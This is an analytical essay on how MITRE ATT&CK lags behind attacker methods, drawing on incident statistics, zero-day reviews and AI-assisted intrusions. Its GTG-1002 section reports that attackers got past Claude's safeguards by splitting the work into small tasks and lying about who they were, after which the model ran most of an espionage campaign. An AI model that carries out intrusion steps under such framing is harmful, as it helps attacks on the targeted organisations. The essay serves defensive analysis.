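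This is a true reclassification. Between December and March, analysts changed the label for the same attacker actions because a new entry had appeared. Late listing is when the catalogue adds a method that is already publicly known. Forged tokens involve both, since MITRE listed a known method late and CISA then relabelled an incident to match.

Other parts of the break-in had labels from the start. MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* (2020), created that January, covers logging in with a token or something similar instead of a password, so it fits the use of a forged token but not the forging.

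Even where labels existed, analysts chose different ones. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2020) compared the mappings that other companies had published that December. FireEye listed seven techniques and ten sub-techniques, Microsoft listed four and six, and Recorded Future's own list, compiled from public reports, had 25 and 14. Some of this variation must come from what each company had seen, but defenders who relied on different lists would have prepared for rather different attacks.

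Relabelling also hides the original gap. MITRE created its campaign entry for SolarWinds in March 2023, and the forged tokens are now mapped there. A study that used today's catalogue would count SolarWinds as a good fit, although CISA could not precisely label one of the attack's most important steps in its first alert. The labels have also kept changing since then. In March 2021 CISA put the use of the tokens partly under Defense Evasion, a tactic that MITRE has since split in two.

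### Login prompts, pasted commands and AI tools

Three later methods had shorter lags than the forged tokens. In each case an existing entry covered at least part of the attack.

The first works against companies that ask staff to approve each login on their phones. An attacker who already has the password triggers the request repeatedly until the user, tired or confused, taps "approve". In December 2021 Mandiant, a security company, described suspected Russian hackers doing this, and in March 2022 Microsoft reported the same behaviour by the extortion group Lapsus$. MITRE added Multi-Factor Authentication Request Generation in April 2022. Until then, an analyst could record the use of the stolen password under Valid Accounts. An existing entry for intercepting login codes fitted badly, because the attacker intercepts nothing and the user grants the access. MITRE made this a full technique,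 though a stricter classifier might call it a new variant of persuading people to let you in.

In a "ClickFix" attack, a web page shows a fake error message or a fake test that the visitor is human, then tells the visitor to fix the problem by copying a command and running it on their own computer. Researchers at the security company Proofpoint saw criminals using the trick in March 2024, and MITRE added the sub-technique Malicious Copy and Paste about a year later. ClickFix was a new variant of an existing technique, User Execution, which already covered attacks that depend on the victim running something and had sub-techniques for malicious links, files and software images. Analysts could therefore label ClickFix as User Execution from the start, but until MITRE added the sub-technique they had to describe the details in prose.

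The lag for attackers obtaining AI tools depends heavily on which report we count as the first appearance. MITRE created the sub-technique Artificial Intelligence on 11 March 2024, less than four weeks after Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hackers linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea were using language models for research, translation and scripting. But the security company Check Point had described criminals trying out ChatGPT on underground forums in January 2023, about 14 months before MITRE added the entry. In the meantime, an analyst could use the parent technique, Obtain Capabilities, which covers buying, stealing or downloading whatever an attack needs. So this too was a new variant of an existing technique.

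### The lags side by side

The table dates each method from the earliest malicious use found. For the login prompts and the AI tools, the date is that of a public report, so the use itself must be older.

| Method | First known malicious use | Entry created | Lag | Closest label before the entry | Kind of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting or destroying data | 1989 | April 2019 | 29 years, of which nearly 4 came after ATT&CK's public release | None for the damage | New goal |
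| Forged SAML tokens | 2017 or earlier | December 2020 | About 3 years or more | Private Keys | New technique |
| Forged web cookies | During the SolarWinds campaign, first seen August 2019 | December 2020 | Up to 16 months | Use Alternate Authentication Material | New variant of the same technique |
| Repeated login prompts | Reported December 2021 | April 2022 | At least 4 months | Valid Accounts | New technique |
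| ClickFix | March 2024 | March 2025 | About 1 year | User Execution | New variant |
| Obtaining AI tools | Reported January 2023 | March 2024 | At least 14 months | Obtain Capabilities | New variant |

Part of each lag comes from MITRE's release schedule. If it publishes twice a year, a method that appears just after a release will usually wait about six months for an entry. The creation dates also make MITRE look slightly faster than it was, because an entry can exist in its files before the public can read it. The release that introduced the SAML entry contains an edit dated 11 January 2021, so the public waited at least 25 days longer than the creation date suggests.

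In the table, the missing goal took longest to get an entry and the variants took less time, but six cases are too few to establish a pattern. The order could easily change, since choosing a different first report for the AI tools cuts the delay from 14 months to less than one.

### Why an average lag would mislead

The table includes only these six methods because each eventually got an entry. It leaves out any method that attackers have used since 2022 but MITRE has never listed, even though the lag for such a method is already at least four years. A study of how long patients survive an illness has the same problem if it counts only those who have died, because it omits the longest survivors and so underestimates the average.

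Publicity probably shortens the lags too. SolarWinds was one of the most closely studied break-ins ever, and MITRE wrote new entries within days of its discovery. We should expect a little-noticed method used against small companies to take longer to get an entry.

The sample is also somewhat biased in the other direction, because it includes only cases in which the catalogue was late. It leaves out any older entry that MITRE based on research and published before a criminal tried the method. Such an entry would have a negative lag. The table therefore doesn't show that MITRE is always late, although MITRE's current admission rule makes early entries unlikely.

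The other main bias comes from missing incident reports. Strom and colleagues write that "the vast majority of incidents discovered are not reported publicly", and victims never discover some incidents. The first known use is therefore often later than the actual first use, which makes the measured lag too short. For example, MITRE's SAML entry lists SolarWinds as its only incident, but the NSA advisory dates malicious use to 2017 or earlier. Someone who relied on the entry alone would date the first use to 2019 or 2020 and miss most of the delay.

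### What a lag costs a defender

If a company plans its defences from ATT&CK, its coverage chart shows no gap for a method that ATT&CK lacks. In November 2020, a company could have had a detection rule for every ATT&CK entry and still not have looked for forged tokens. If it also built its exercises from ATT&CK, its staff would not have practised against forged tokens either.

The harm from a missing entry depends on the advice in the closest existing one. A company that guarded its signing key because of the Private Keys entry would have made tokens harder to forge. But if the attackers already had the key, advice about stolen accounts could have led the company to fix the wrong thing. Changing a user's password does not cancel a forged token, which works without the password. The advice in the SAML entry is now to replace the signing certificate twice in quick succession, which cancels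 the tokens made with the old one. Similarly, a company that read the entry on intercepted login codes might have spent money on protecting the codes, which would not help when its own employee approves the login.

The delay probably did less harm with ClickFix. A company that monitors commands on its computers has a fair chance of noticing a malicious one, however the attacker got the user to run it. The weak point was staff training, since an employee who had learned to distrust links and attachments might still follow instructions to paste a command.

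Companies that wait can also lose evidence. In January 2021 CISA warned that records of activity in Microsoft's cloud services were unlikely to survive beyond 90 days, and it dated the first compromises to March 2020 or earlier. A company that began searching on the day of that warning could expect records going back to about 10 October 2020, which already left out more than six months of possible intrusion. A company that waited for the labelled list of 17 March 2021 could expect records only from about 17 December 2020, when the campaign was already public and the attackers knew that people were looking for them.

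Companies that read beyond the catalogue did not have to wait for an entry to start looking for the attack. CISA gave no technique label for the forging in its January alert, but it told defenders to look for logins to cloud services with no matching record on the company's own sign-in server. Reiner's description of the attack had been public since 2017, so a security team could have begun working on such a check three years before the attack had an entry.

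## What do incident and vulnerability records say about how rare new methods are?

Attackers mostly reuse a small number of familiar methods, according to incident reports, automated detections and Google's reviews of exploited software flaws. These records count what attackers did rather than what MITRE chose to list, but most of them use ATT&CK's labels, so a method without a label can't appear in those under its own name.

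### A few techniques account for most recorded activity

The most careful count of published incidents comes from Rahman, Basak and colleagues (2024), in *Attackers reveal their arsenal*. They began with the sources that MITRE cites in version 12 of ATT&CK as evidence that a group or program used a technique, and dropped those that didn't describe a real attack step by step. They also merged reports about the same group or program that appeared within two months of each other, because in a sample these usually covered the same incident. This left 667 reports from 2008 to 2022. Each counted as one attack, with the techniques MITRE had mapped to it, about 16 on average.

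The reports contained 10,370 mentions of techniques, and 60 of the catalogue's 594 entries accounted for 66% of them. The most common was Ingress Tool Transfer, in which an attacker copies more tools onto the victim's machine. In 46% of the reports the attackers looked up basic facts about the victim's system, and in 45% they disguised their files or code.

Rahman and colleagues also tested whether each technique's share of reports rose or fell between 2018 and 2022. They found 27 techniques rising, 5 falling and 562 with no significant trend. The 562 are weak evidence of stability, because the test used only five yearly values and could detect little except an unbroken rise or fall. It is more informative that none of the 60 common techniques was falling, which suggests that attackers keep methods that work.

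MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense counted detections instead of reports. In its Sightings project, security companies and other large firms contributed about 1.6 million detections from August 2021 to September 2023. Fifteen techniques made up 82% of them. The most common was Command and Scripting Interpreter, which covers running commands through tools such as PowerShell.

| Source | Observations | Share of the most common entries | Listed entries never seen |
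|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 10,370 mentions, 2008–2022 | 60 entries: 66% | 142 of 594 (24%) |
| Center for Threat-Informed Defense | About 1.6 million detections, 2021–2023 | 15 techniques: 82% | 272 of 625 (44%) |

The Sightings figure is more concentrated partly because the project counts individual detections, and a malicious program that runs a thousand commands can produce a thousand of them. Rahman and colleagues count a technique only once per attack.

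Both collections lack a large part of the catalogue. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* likewise found that 36% of the techniques appeared in none of 22 industry sources. Attackers may rarely need these methods, which would give them little reason to invent more. Or they may use some of them where nobody is monitoring. The Sightings detections came overwhelmingly from Windows machines, so they would include few methods that work only on other systems.

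More recent data show that attackers can change their behaviour substantially without using new techniques. Security Boulevard's *80% of Att&Ck Mitre Techniques Now Dedicated to Evasion and Persistence* (2026) reports that the security company Picus analysed 1.1 million malicious files and mapped 15.5 million actions from 2025. Picus found 38% less encryption of victims' data, the core of ransomware, and much more use of techniques for staying hidden. This is a major change for a company deciding what to defend against, but every action had an ATT&CK label because Picus had mapped them all to ATT&CK.

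The same circularity limits the study by Rahman and colleagues. Their reports and labels both came from ATT&CK, so they could not have found any unlisted techniques. They also applied the 2022 catalogue to older attacks, which hides gaps in earlier versions, such as the one for forged SAML tokens.

### Flaws exploited before a fix existed

A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers exploit before its maker has released a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for such flaws, compared the known cases each year with earlier flaws and published research. Its reviewers could call an attack new because they didn't have to choose from ATT&CK's list.

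Vulnerability records track individual flaws, which are a finer level of detail than techniques. An attacker who breaks into a mail server through an unknown flaw is still using Exploit Public-Facing Application, a technique ATT&CK has listed for years. A zero-day is always new to the software's maker, but it can be exploited with a method already in the catalogue.

| Year | Zero-days in the review | What the reviewers found |
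|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 closely related to flaws already made public (25%) |
| 2021 | 58 | 2 that stood out as novel (3%) |
| 2022 | 41 | 17 variants of flaws already reported (41%) |
| 2025 | 90 | Familiar types of flaw still common |

The 2020 figure comes from Stone (2021), *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*. Some of those attacks worked again after changing only a line or two of code. Software makers had often blocked the attacker's particular route without fixing the underlying flaw. Stone (2022) reviewed the first half of 2022 and found that at least 9 of 18 zero-days were variants of previously patched flaws.

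Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reports 17 variants for the whole of 2022, a share of 41%, up from 25%. Eight of the 17 were related to flaws that attackers had already exploited as zero-days in 2020 or 2021. Google suggests that software makers may have fixed flaws less thoroughly, or that reviewers may have become better at recognising variants, so the increase does not necessarily mean that attackers became less inventive.

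The other 24 zero-days of 2022 were not necessarily new methods, because a flaw can have no close relative and still be of a very common type, such as a program writing past the end of the memory set aside for it. *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022) is more useful here because it directly addresses novelty. It identifies two of 58 cases as novel, both part of FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones through the iMessage app. One exploited an ordinary flaw in an exceptionally sophisticated way. The other escaped a sandbox, a barrier that confines a program, using only errors in the software's logic, whereas attackers usually corrupt its memory.

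Two of 58 zero-days is about 3%, but this figure reflects specialists' judgement about which attacks impressed them, and another panel might have chosen differently. The share for all attacks could well be lower, because most intruders never need a zero-day.

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), the latest annual review, counts 90 zero-days in 2025, after 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. It sorts them by type of flaw but doesn't report how many were variants, so we can't use it to continue the series that rose from 25% to 41%. Memory-handling errors made up roughly 35%, and simple command injection flaws were common in business equipment. The review does report new methods in one area, phones, where companies that sell spyware found ways past recently added barriers. This suggests that attackers develop new methods when better defences force them to, and otherwise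 reuse methods they know.

So far, AI seems to have changed the pace of this work more than its nature. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined disclosures and attacks through August 2026. Greig (2026) reported in *Google* that attackers exploited 141 distinct vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. These totals include flaws that already had fixes, so they aren't comparable with the 90 zero-days. Google attributed the rise to attackers quickly exploiting serious flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". One of its analysts thought attackers might be using AI to compare software before and after a fix, which can reveal the flaw and help them attack anyone who hasn't updated. This is a familiar method, but using AI for it would leave companies less time to install fixes.

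### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Suppose analysts have labelled 1,000 attacker actions, and 20 techniques appear among them exactly once. They want to know how likely it is that the next action will belong to a technique they haven't seen. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, divides the number of classes seen once (N₁) by the number of observations (N):

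N₁ / N = 20 / 1,000 = 2%

To see why this works, suppose we remove each of the 1,000 actions in turn and check whether its technique still appears among the other 999. Any technique that occurred at least twice will still be there. Only the 20 one-off actions used a technique that would be new to someone who had seen just the other 999, so we get 20 surprises in 1,000 trials.

The algebra gives the same result. If a technique makes up a fraction p of all actions, the chance that it is absent from the first N − 1 observations and appears in the next is p(1 − p)^(N−1). Adding this up over all techniques gives the chance that the next action after N − 1 observations uses an unseen technique, which is also the average value of N₁ / N. This assumes that actions are independent and that attackers keep using techniques in the same proportions.

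Unseen techniques can be rare among individual actions but much more common among incidents. If each action has a 2% chance of using an unseen technique, an intrusion with 15 independent actions has a 1 − 0.98^15, or about 26%, chance of including at least one. *Investigating co-occurrences of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (Rahman and Williams, 2022) found that attackers often use certain techniques together, so real actions are not independent and the true figure would be different.

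The estimate also depends on how records count actions. Suppose an automated tool logs another 9,000 copies of one familiar command. The analysts now have 10,000 observations and still only 20 techniques seen once, so the estimate falls to 0.2%, even though attackers haven't changed. Applying the formula to the raw Sightings detections would create the same problem.

The most serious limitation arises when analysts can use only listed labels. The 2% then refers to techniques that are on the list but absent from the records, like the 142 entries that Rahman and colleagues never found. It does not measure methods missing from the list.

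ClickFix, which tricks users into pasting and running a command, shows how the estimate can miss a new method. At first it fitted only under User Execution, which was already very common, so counting it there would not have changed the number of techniques seen once. If the closest label had been one seen only once before, that number would have dropped from 20 to 19, and the new method would have lowered the estimated chance of a surprise.

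If analysts have seen every entry in the catalogue at least twice, the estimate is exactly zero, no matter how many unlisted methods attackers are using.

To estimate how often attackers use unlisted methods, analysts would need a "none of these" label and a way to sort those cases into distinct kinds. If ten such kinds appeared once each in 1,000 actions, the chance that the next action would be of yet another unlisted kind would be about 1%. This would still be a forecast from past behaviour, so if a new AI model made a previously impractical attack easy, last year's records would be a poor guide to how often attackers would use it.

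### A rare method can do much of the harm

Counts of techniques give every action the same weight, so checking which version of Windows a computer runs adds as much to the total as encrypting a hospital's files. The most common techniques are often routine steps that do little damage on their own.

The same problem affects counts of attacks. In an invented example, 98 of 100 break-ins use familiar methods and cost $100,000 each, while two use a new method and cost $10 million each. The new method appears in 2% of the break-ins but causes about two thirds of the losses. There is reason to expect some imbalance like this in real attacks, because defenders may have no detection rule or fix ready for a new method, so the attacker can reach many victims before anyone responds.

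Charrier and colleagues describe an example from the 2025 zero-days, an extortion campaign against customers of Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use to manage their operations. The attackers were exploiting an unknown flaw by 9 August, weeks before a fix was available, and later wrote to executives at numerous organisations to say they had stolen the organisations' data. The techniques were ordinary, but the new flaw was enough to expose many companies at once.

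However, familiar methods may still do most of the harm. They are cheap, many more criminals can use them, and many victims are still vulnerable to them. Google's 2022 review says one reason the number of zero-days might fall is that attackers don't need them if phishing and already-public flaws work well enough. To settle the question, we would need data on losses by method, which counts of techniques or flaws don't provide.

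### New methods are harder to detect

The records include only attacks that somebody noticed. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense warns that changes in its data over time may reflect what defenders can detect rather than what attackers do. Scheduled Task/Job, which covers setting a program to run at a chosen time, was the most common technique in the first round of Sightings but was not in the top 15 in the second. A change in the contributors or their tools seems a more likely explanation than attackers almost giving up the technique.

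Machines generated most of the Sightings labels, and nobody checked them by hand. An automated tool reports what its makers wrote rules for, and they write rules mainly for behaviour they know about. New methods are therefore likely to be under-represented. If 5% of attacks used a new method, and defenders detected half of the familiar attacks but only a tenth of the new ones, the new method would make up about 1% of detected attacks. (These are invented figures too.)

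The zero-day reviews show that detection and disclosure can strongly affect a count. The number rose from 25 in 2020 to 58 in 2021, and Stone attributed most of the increase to better detection and more disclosure. Apple and Google's Android team had begun to state when attackers had exploited a flaw. Without those statements, the public would probably not have known about at least 12 of the 58. Counts for past years can also change, and Google's 2023 review gives the total for 2021 as 69.

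Some attacks leave defenders little to find. Google's 2022 review discusses "zero-click" attacks, which need no action by the victim. They may run before a phone shows any sign of an incoming message, and they have no suspicious link for a security tool to catch. Nobody publicly disclosed a zero-click attack detected in 2022, but Google knew that several attackers were using them. Charrier and colleagues see a similar problem with routers and other devices at the edge of a company's network, most of which can't run the usual monitoring software. They counted 14 zero-days in such devices in 2025 and expect the true number was higher.

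Publication bias can have the opposite effect. A security company gains more attention from reporting an unusual attack than from reporting its hundredth ordinary phishing case, so published reports may over-represent new methods among the attacks that defenders detect. Rahman and colleagues relied on such reports, and we can't tell whether this bias outweighs the effect of undetected attacks. Detections from inside victims' networks are less affected by publication bias, but they miss preparation done elsewhere, such as the activity in the accounts Anthropic banned.

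## Did the AI-enabled intrusions of 2025 and 2026 use unlisted techniques?

Anthropic matched every malicious action it recorded in 832 banned accounts to an ATT&CK entry, and the best-documented AI-enabled break-ins also consist almost entirely of listed techniques. In the most serious cases, a model chose and ran many of the steps itself, which was new and has no ATT&CK entry. However, Anthropic's method was very unlikely to find an unlisted technique, so the individual cases are better evidence than Anthropic's totals.

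### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

Guru and colleagues drew their 832 accounts from those that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and mapped them to v18 of ATT&CK, the current version at the time. This produced 13,873 observations, which covered 482 entries and all 14 tactics in that version. About 99% of the observations came under ATT&CK's Enterprise list and the rest under its list for mobile devices.

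The Enterprise list had 691 entries in v18 and the mobile list had roughly 120. In one year, accounts using one company's models together covered about 60% of these entries. The median account used AI for 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues remark that five years ago this breadth might have been a sign of a mature, well-funded operation. Sixteen is close to the average number of techniques that Rahman and colleagues found in published incident reports.

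But the two figures measure different things. An incident report describes what attackers did to a victim. Anthropic's data also include people who only asked a model to write code for a technique, so someone who requested a program that steals files could be counted under Data from Local System even if nobody ran it.

| Use of AI | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Develop Capabilities, mostly writing malware | 69% |
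| Obfuscated Files or Information | 65% |
| Data from Local System | 56% |
| Impair Defenses | 55% |
| Process Injection | 30% |
| Any technique under Lateral Movement | 6.5% |

The last row covers 54 accounts. Most people wanted help building tools and hiding them, and few used a model to move between machines inside a victim's network. Attacks on cloud systems and on the software that manages a company's user accounts were also less common in the data than in break-ins generally.

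These habits changed little over the year, and the median was 16 techniques in both halves. Account Discovery, in which an intruder looks up which user accounts exist, rose by 8.9%, and Automated Exfiltration rose by 6.2%. Develop Capabilities fell by 12% and Phishing by 8.6%. This suggests that slightly more people were using models inside networks they had already entered. Attackers wanted help with a different mix of listed techniques, and all four entries are older than the AI models involved.

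### Why the accounts became riskier

The most striking change in the study is in Anthropic's risk score. About 33% of the accounts in the first half of the year scored as medium risk or higher, compared with 56% in the second half. The score runs from 0 to 100 and has three parts:

- Threat, up to 35 points: how clear the person's malicious intent is, how skilled they seem and how they try to avoid detection.
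- Vulnerability, up to 35 points: how far the model could help with the harm, and how easily the person could automate actions through the product they used.
- Impact, up to 30 points: the actual or possible consequences.

Traditional risk formulas multiply factors such as threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks one of them will fail. Guru and colleagues add them instead. Suppose an account scores 25 for threat and 30 for vulnerability, but 0 for impact because investigators know of no victim. Multiplication would give zero, even though the person may have working malware. Addition gives 55, so the account still gets attention. The drawback is that the score does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

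The score also doesn't measure novelty. Someone who used a model to steal passwords in a well-known way could score higher than someone who tried an original technique and failed. So the rise from 33% to 56% is a reason to worry about AI misuse, but it doesn't show whether the methods were new. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that part of the rise may also come from better detection.

Guru and colleagues found that lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that used AI for it averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Some of this difference probably comes from how accounts are scored, since investigators get clearer evidence of intent and consequences when someone is working inside a victim's network. Guru and colleagues checked for this kind of circularity in one component, technical skill, which Anthropic's model Claude had graded,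 and found that removing it left the ranking of accounts almost unchanged. They report no similar check for impact, where the problem seems more likely.

The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with Anthropic's risk score (0.27), explaining about 7% of the variation. A company that judged attackers by the number of techniques they used would therefore miss most of the differences in risk, as Anthropic measures it.

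### Could the study have found an unlisted technique?

All 13,873 observations matched an ATT&CK entry. This is weak evidence that attackers did nothing new, because the way Guru and colleagues built the data set made the result almost inevitable.

The researchers chose accounts they knew enough about to map, so accounts whose activity was hard to map were less likely to be in the sample. They then turned each account's summary into a list of ATT&CK techniques, and they do not report a category for behaviour that fitted no entry. Any unusual behaviour in a summary would have been put under the nearest broad label or left out of the count, so the study could have reported a perfect match even if 20 accounts had used an unlisted technique.

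The next ATT&CK release is a partial check on this result. In April 2026, five weeks before the study came out, MITRE added the techniques Generate Content and Query Public AI Services. Some of the 832 accounts were very probably used to do these things, since asking a model to write a phishing message is one of the simplest ways to misuse it. Guru and colleagues were using v18, so they had to classify such behaviour under other techniques, and they were able to. All the behaviour could therefore be matched to v18 even though MITRE soon decided that v18 lacked useful entries for what AI users were doing.

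The sample also includes only people whom Anthropic caught misusing its models. An attacker with an original method might prefer a model that runs on their own computer, where no company can read the prompts. Anthropic's detection systems may also be worse at spotting misuse that doesn't resemble earlier misuse.

Guru and colleagues describe some unlisted behaviour, such as a model deciding in real time where to go next. They learned about it by investigating how GTG-1002 worked, not from the mapping.

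### Verizon's test for rare techniques

Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecommunications company's annual study of data breaches, uses 11 months of data from Anthropic on 793 accounts that Anthropic had banned. The median account sought help with about 15 techniques, and fewer than 1% of accounts were rated high or critical risk. Anthropic later extended the same data to 12 months for its own study. The two publications agree partly because they describe nearly the same accounts, so we shouldn't count them as independent findings.

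Verizon's analysts tested whether AI was helping attackers use techniques that had previously been too difficult for most of them. For each technique in the data, they counted how many programs in MITRE's list of malicious and offensive software were known to use it. The median was 55 programs. Fewer than 2.5% of the observed techniques had one such program or none. These rare techniques included hiding malicious code in the firmware that starts a computer before its operating system loads.

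This is fairly good evidence that most AI users were asking for help with familiar tasks. An attacker who wants to disguise a file can already choose from dozens of programs that do it, and a model saves some effort. But the test can't detect techniques that ATT&CK doesn't list. Verizon notes that Anthropic's analysis used ATT&CK's labels, so "rare" means uncommon within the catalogue. The test could also miss a new way of carrying out a common technique. If a model devised an original way to insert code into a running program, the analysts would label it Process Injection and score it as common.

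Verizon also compared the AI data with its own breach records. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted methods of getting into a network, but the share of breaches that began with phishing had barely changed in several years. Verizon suggests that AI may help less experienced criminals write better messages without making those messages much more successful against companies. The comparison does not cover fraud against individuals, where better writing might matter more.

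Exploiting software flaws made up another 32% of the AI-assisted entry methods, and this method did become more common in Verizon's breaches. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that attackers got in through flaws in 31% of breaches, up from 20% the year before. That put flaws ahead of stolen passwords for the first time. The announcement links the change to AI, which it says cut attackers' preparation from months to hours.

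Slower repairs may explain some of the increase. The security blogger jcmunera (2026), in *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, cites Verizon's figures on flaws that the US government lists as already under attack. Organisations fully fixed 26% of these in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Attackers would have had more unfixed flaws to exploit even without AI. Whatever the cause, the increase is in how often attackers use a technique that ATT&CK has listed for years.

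### GTG-1002: a model runs the intrusion

Individual cases can reveal more than these totals, because investigators usually describe what happened before anyone assigns labels. The table covers four well-documented ones.

| Case | Date | What the model did | Main kind of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | September 2025 | Ran most steps of an espionage campaign | New combination |
| Breach of Mexican government agencies | December 2025 to February 2026 | Ran commands for a human operator, while another model analysed stolen data | New combination |
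| LAMEHUG | July 2025 | Supplied commands to malware while it ran | New variant |
| LazyWiper | December 2025 | Probably wrote the malware | None |

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) disclosed the GTG-1002 intrusions. The attackers, probably linked to China, targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and got into some of them. They ran Claude Code on a computer set up for security testing and connected it to ordinary, freely available hacking tools. To get past the model's safeguards, they split the work into small tasks and lied to it about who they were. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work.

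According to Guru and colleagues, the model searched for exposed services, broke in through a flaw in a web server, collected keys and passwords, and used them to move through a victim's cloud systems. It then gathered and compressed tens of thousands of records. The attackers set the strategy and directed the final download of the data, keeping the most consequential decision for themselves. The model did the work in between, which would otherwise occupy a skilled team.

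All of these steps have labels. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* lists 26 entries, 22 of which describe Claude Code carrying out the action or helping with it. Replacing "Claude Code" with "the intruder" throughout would leave nearly all the labels unchanged. The clearest exception is the sub-technique Artificial Intelligence, which covers obtaining an AI tool. It records that the attackers had access to a model but not what they let it do.

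MITRE's list has 26 entries, while Anthropic's has 30 techniques. Guru and colleagues name three that are missing from MITRE's page: logging in to other machines over a remote connection, exploiting flaws in internal services, and compressing stolen data. MITRE's summary of the campaign mentions lateral movement, but none of its entries belongs to the Lateral Movement tactic. MITRE instead records the model's use of stolen passwords inside the network under Valid Accounts. Lateral movement best predicted a high risk score in Anthropic's study, yet it has no entry of its own in MITRE's account of Anthropic's most dangerous case. The lists may differ because MITRE worked from Anthropic's published reports, while Anthropic had its own records.

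Two of MITRE's labels fit only loosely. MITRE files the model's running notes on the attack under Generate Content, an entry written mainly for material such as phishing messages and forged documents. It also uses Automated Collection for data that the model gathered without human direction, but that entry is much older than AI agents and covers a simple script that copies every file of a certain type. An analyst who saw only that label could not tell whether the attacker had used such a script or an agent that read the files and decided which ones mattered.

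Automatic attacks are not new. In 2017, NotPetya spread from machine to machine without anyone directing it. But a self-spreading program follows rules its makers wrote in advance, and it stops or fails when it encounters something they did not plan for. Guru and colleagues write that GTG-1002's agent changed its approach when it came across unfamiliar systems, including one that checks whether software packages are genuine. Human intruders do this routinely, but it was new for software to do it across several stages of a real intrusion.

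The evidence for this comes from one company. According to an SC Media column published within a day of Anthropic's announcement, governments, victims or independent researchers usually help confirm such disclosures. MITRE added the campaign to ATT&CK in April 2026, but the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Campaigns : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* shows that both references for the entry are Anthropic's own publications, so the entry adds little independent support. The lack of independent confirmation matters more for the claim about orchestration than for the individual techniques. A victim could find traces of the scanning and the stolen passwords, but would struggle to prove that a model had decided what to do next.

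### The breach of Mexican government agencies

Researchers had better independent evidence in the second case because they recovered the attacker's records from rented servers. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) describes how one operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The affected data included tax records, patient files and the civil registry. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* attributes the breach to a small group instead. It credits the investigation to Gambit Security, which published its findings on 24 February.

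The recovered records contain 1,088 prompts from the attacker and 5,317 commands that AI executed over 34 sessions, or about 32 prompts per session and five commands per prompt. The operator therefore gave instructions fairly often, and seems to have worked with AI as a fast assistant rather than setting a target and waiting. We can't compare these figures directly with Anthropic's 80–90% for GTG-1002, because a prompt might set a broad goal or correct a typing mistake.

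The operator used Claude Code to write code that exploited flaws, map the victims' networks and gain higher levels of access. The operator used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to process the data taken from the servers and produce intelligence reports, then used those reports to give Claude new tasks. Check Point Research considers this way of running the campaign a more important lesson than the size of the breach.

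ATT&CK has long-standing entries for exploiting flaws, exploring a network and gaining higher privileges, so Claude's part is easy to label. GPT-4.1's part is harder to label because, although ATT&CK covers collecting data and removing it from the victim's network, reading the stolen data happens on the attacker's side, where the victim can't observe it. The Query Public AI Services technique does not quite fit either, because it concerns what an attacker can learn about a target from a public chatbot rather than analyzing stolen files.

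This is probably the closest any of the four cases comes to an unlisted step. Spies have always read what they steal, but reading used to take so long that an attacker with millions of records might use only a few of them. If a model can read them within hours and pick out the passwords and system descriptions, the attacker can use those to plan the next stage of the same break-in. Defenders would then have less time between the first theft and the next intrusion, even though each intrusion would look familiar.

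MITRE added the Mexican breach to ATT&CK as a campaign on 13 October 2026, almost eight months after Gambit Security's publication. By then other attackers, or perhaps the same one, had attacked similar targets. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes attacks on Mexican federal bodies in April and June 2026 in which the attackers used AI models for troubleshooting. They had prepared internet addresses for the campaign in February, with names that pointed to the intended targets. Troubleshooting is a modest role for AI. An attacker can ask a model why a command failed, and the attack that follows will have the same labels as one by someone who already knew.

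### Malware that asks a model what to do

In July 2025, Ukraine's national computer emergency team found a program called LAMEHUG in phishing emails to government officials. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Software : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* reproduces MITRE's description of LAMEHUG as the first known malware to build AI directly into its attack. While running on a victim's computer, the program sent requests to language models hosted by Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models. The models returned commands for exploring the computer, stealing data and changing the system. MITRE attributes LAMEHUG to APT28, a Russian hacking group.

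ATT&CK had entries for the purposes LAMEHUG's commands served, but LAMEHUG differed from ordinary malware in where it got those commands. Ordinary malware either carries its commands with it or receives them from a server the attacker controls, so security tools search files for suspicious commands and block known malicious servers. LAMEHUG's commands were not in its file, and they came from a legitimate service that many companies use.

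Even LAMEHUG's method has a close predecessor in ATT&CK's technique Web Service, listed under Command and Control, which covers malware that receives instructions through legitimate websites such as social networks. In those cases a person writes the instructions and leaves them on the site, whereas a model writes LAMEHUG's instructions on request, so the attacker does not need to be present. LAMEHUG's method is therefore a new variant of a listed technique, although someone who gave more weight to who writes the commands could defend calling it a new technique.

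The argument for a separate entry would be that this malware calls for a different method of detection. A company might look for programs that contact an AI service without a reason to, rather than for secret messages on a social network. But this sign will become less useful as more ordinary software relies on language models. In April 2026, nine months after LAMEHUG was discovered, MITRE recorded it as a piece of software but did not add a technique for malware that queries a model.

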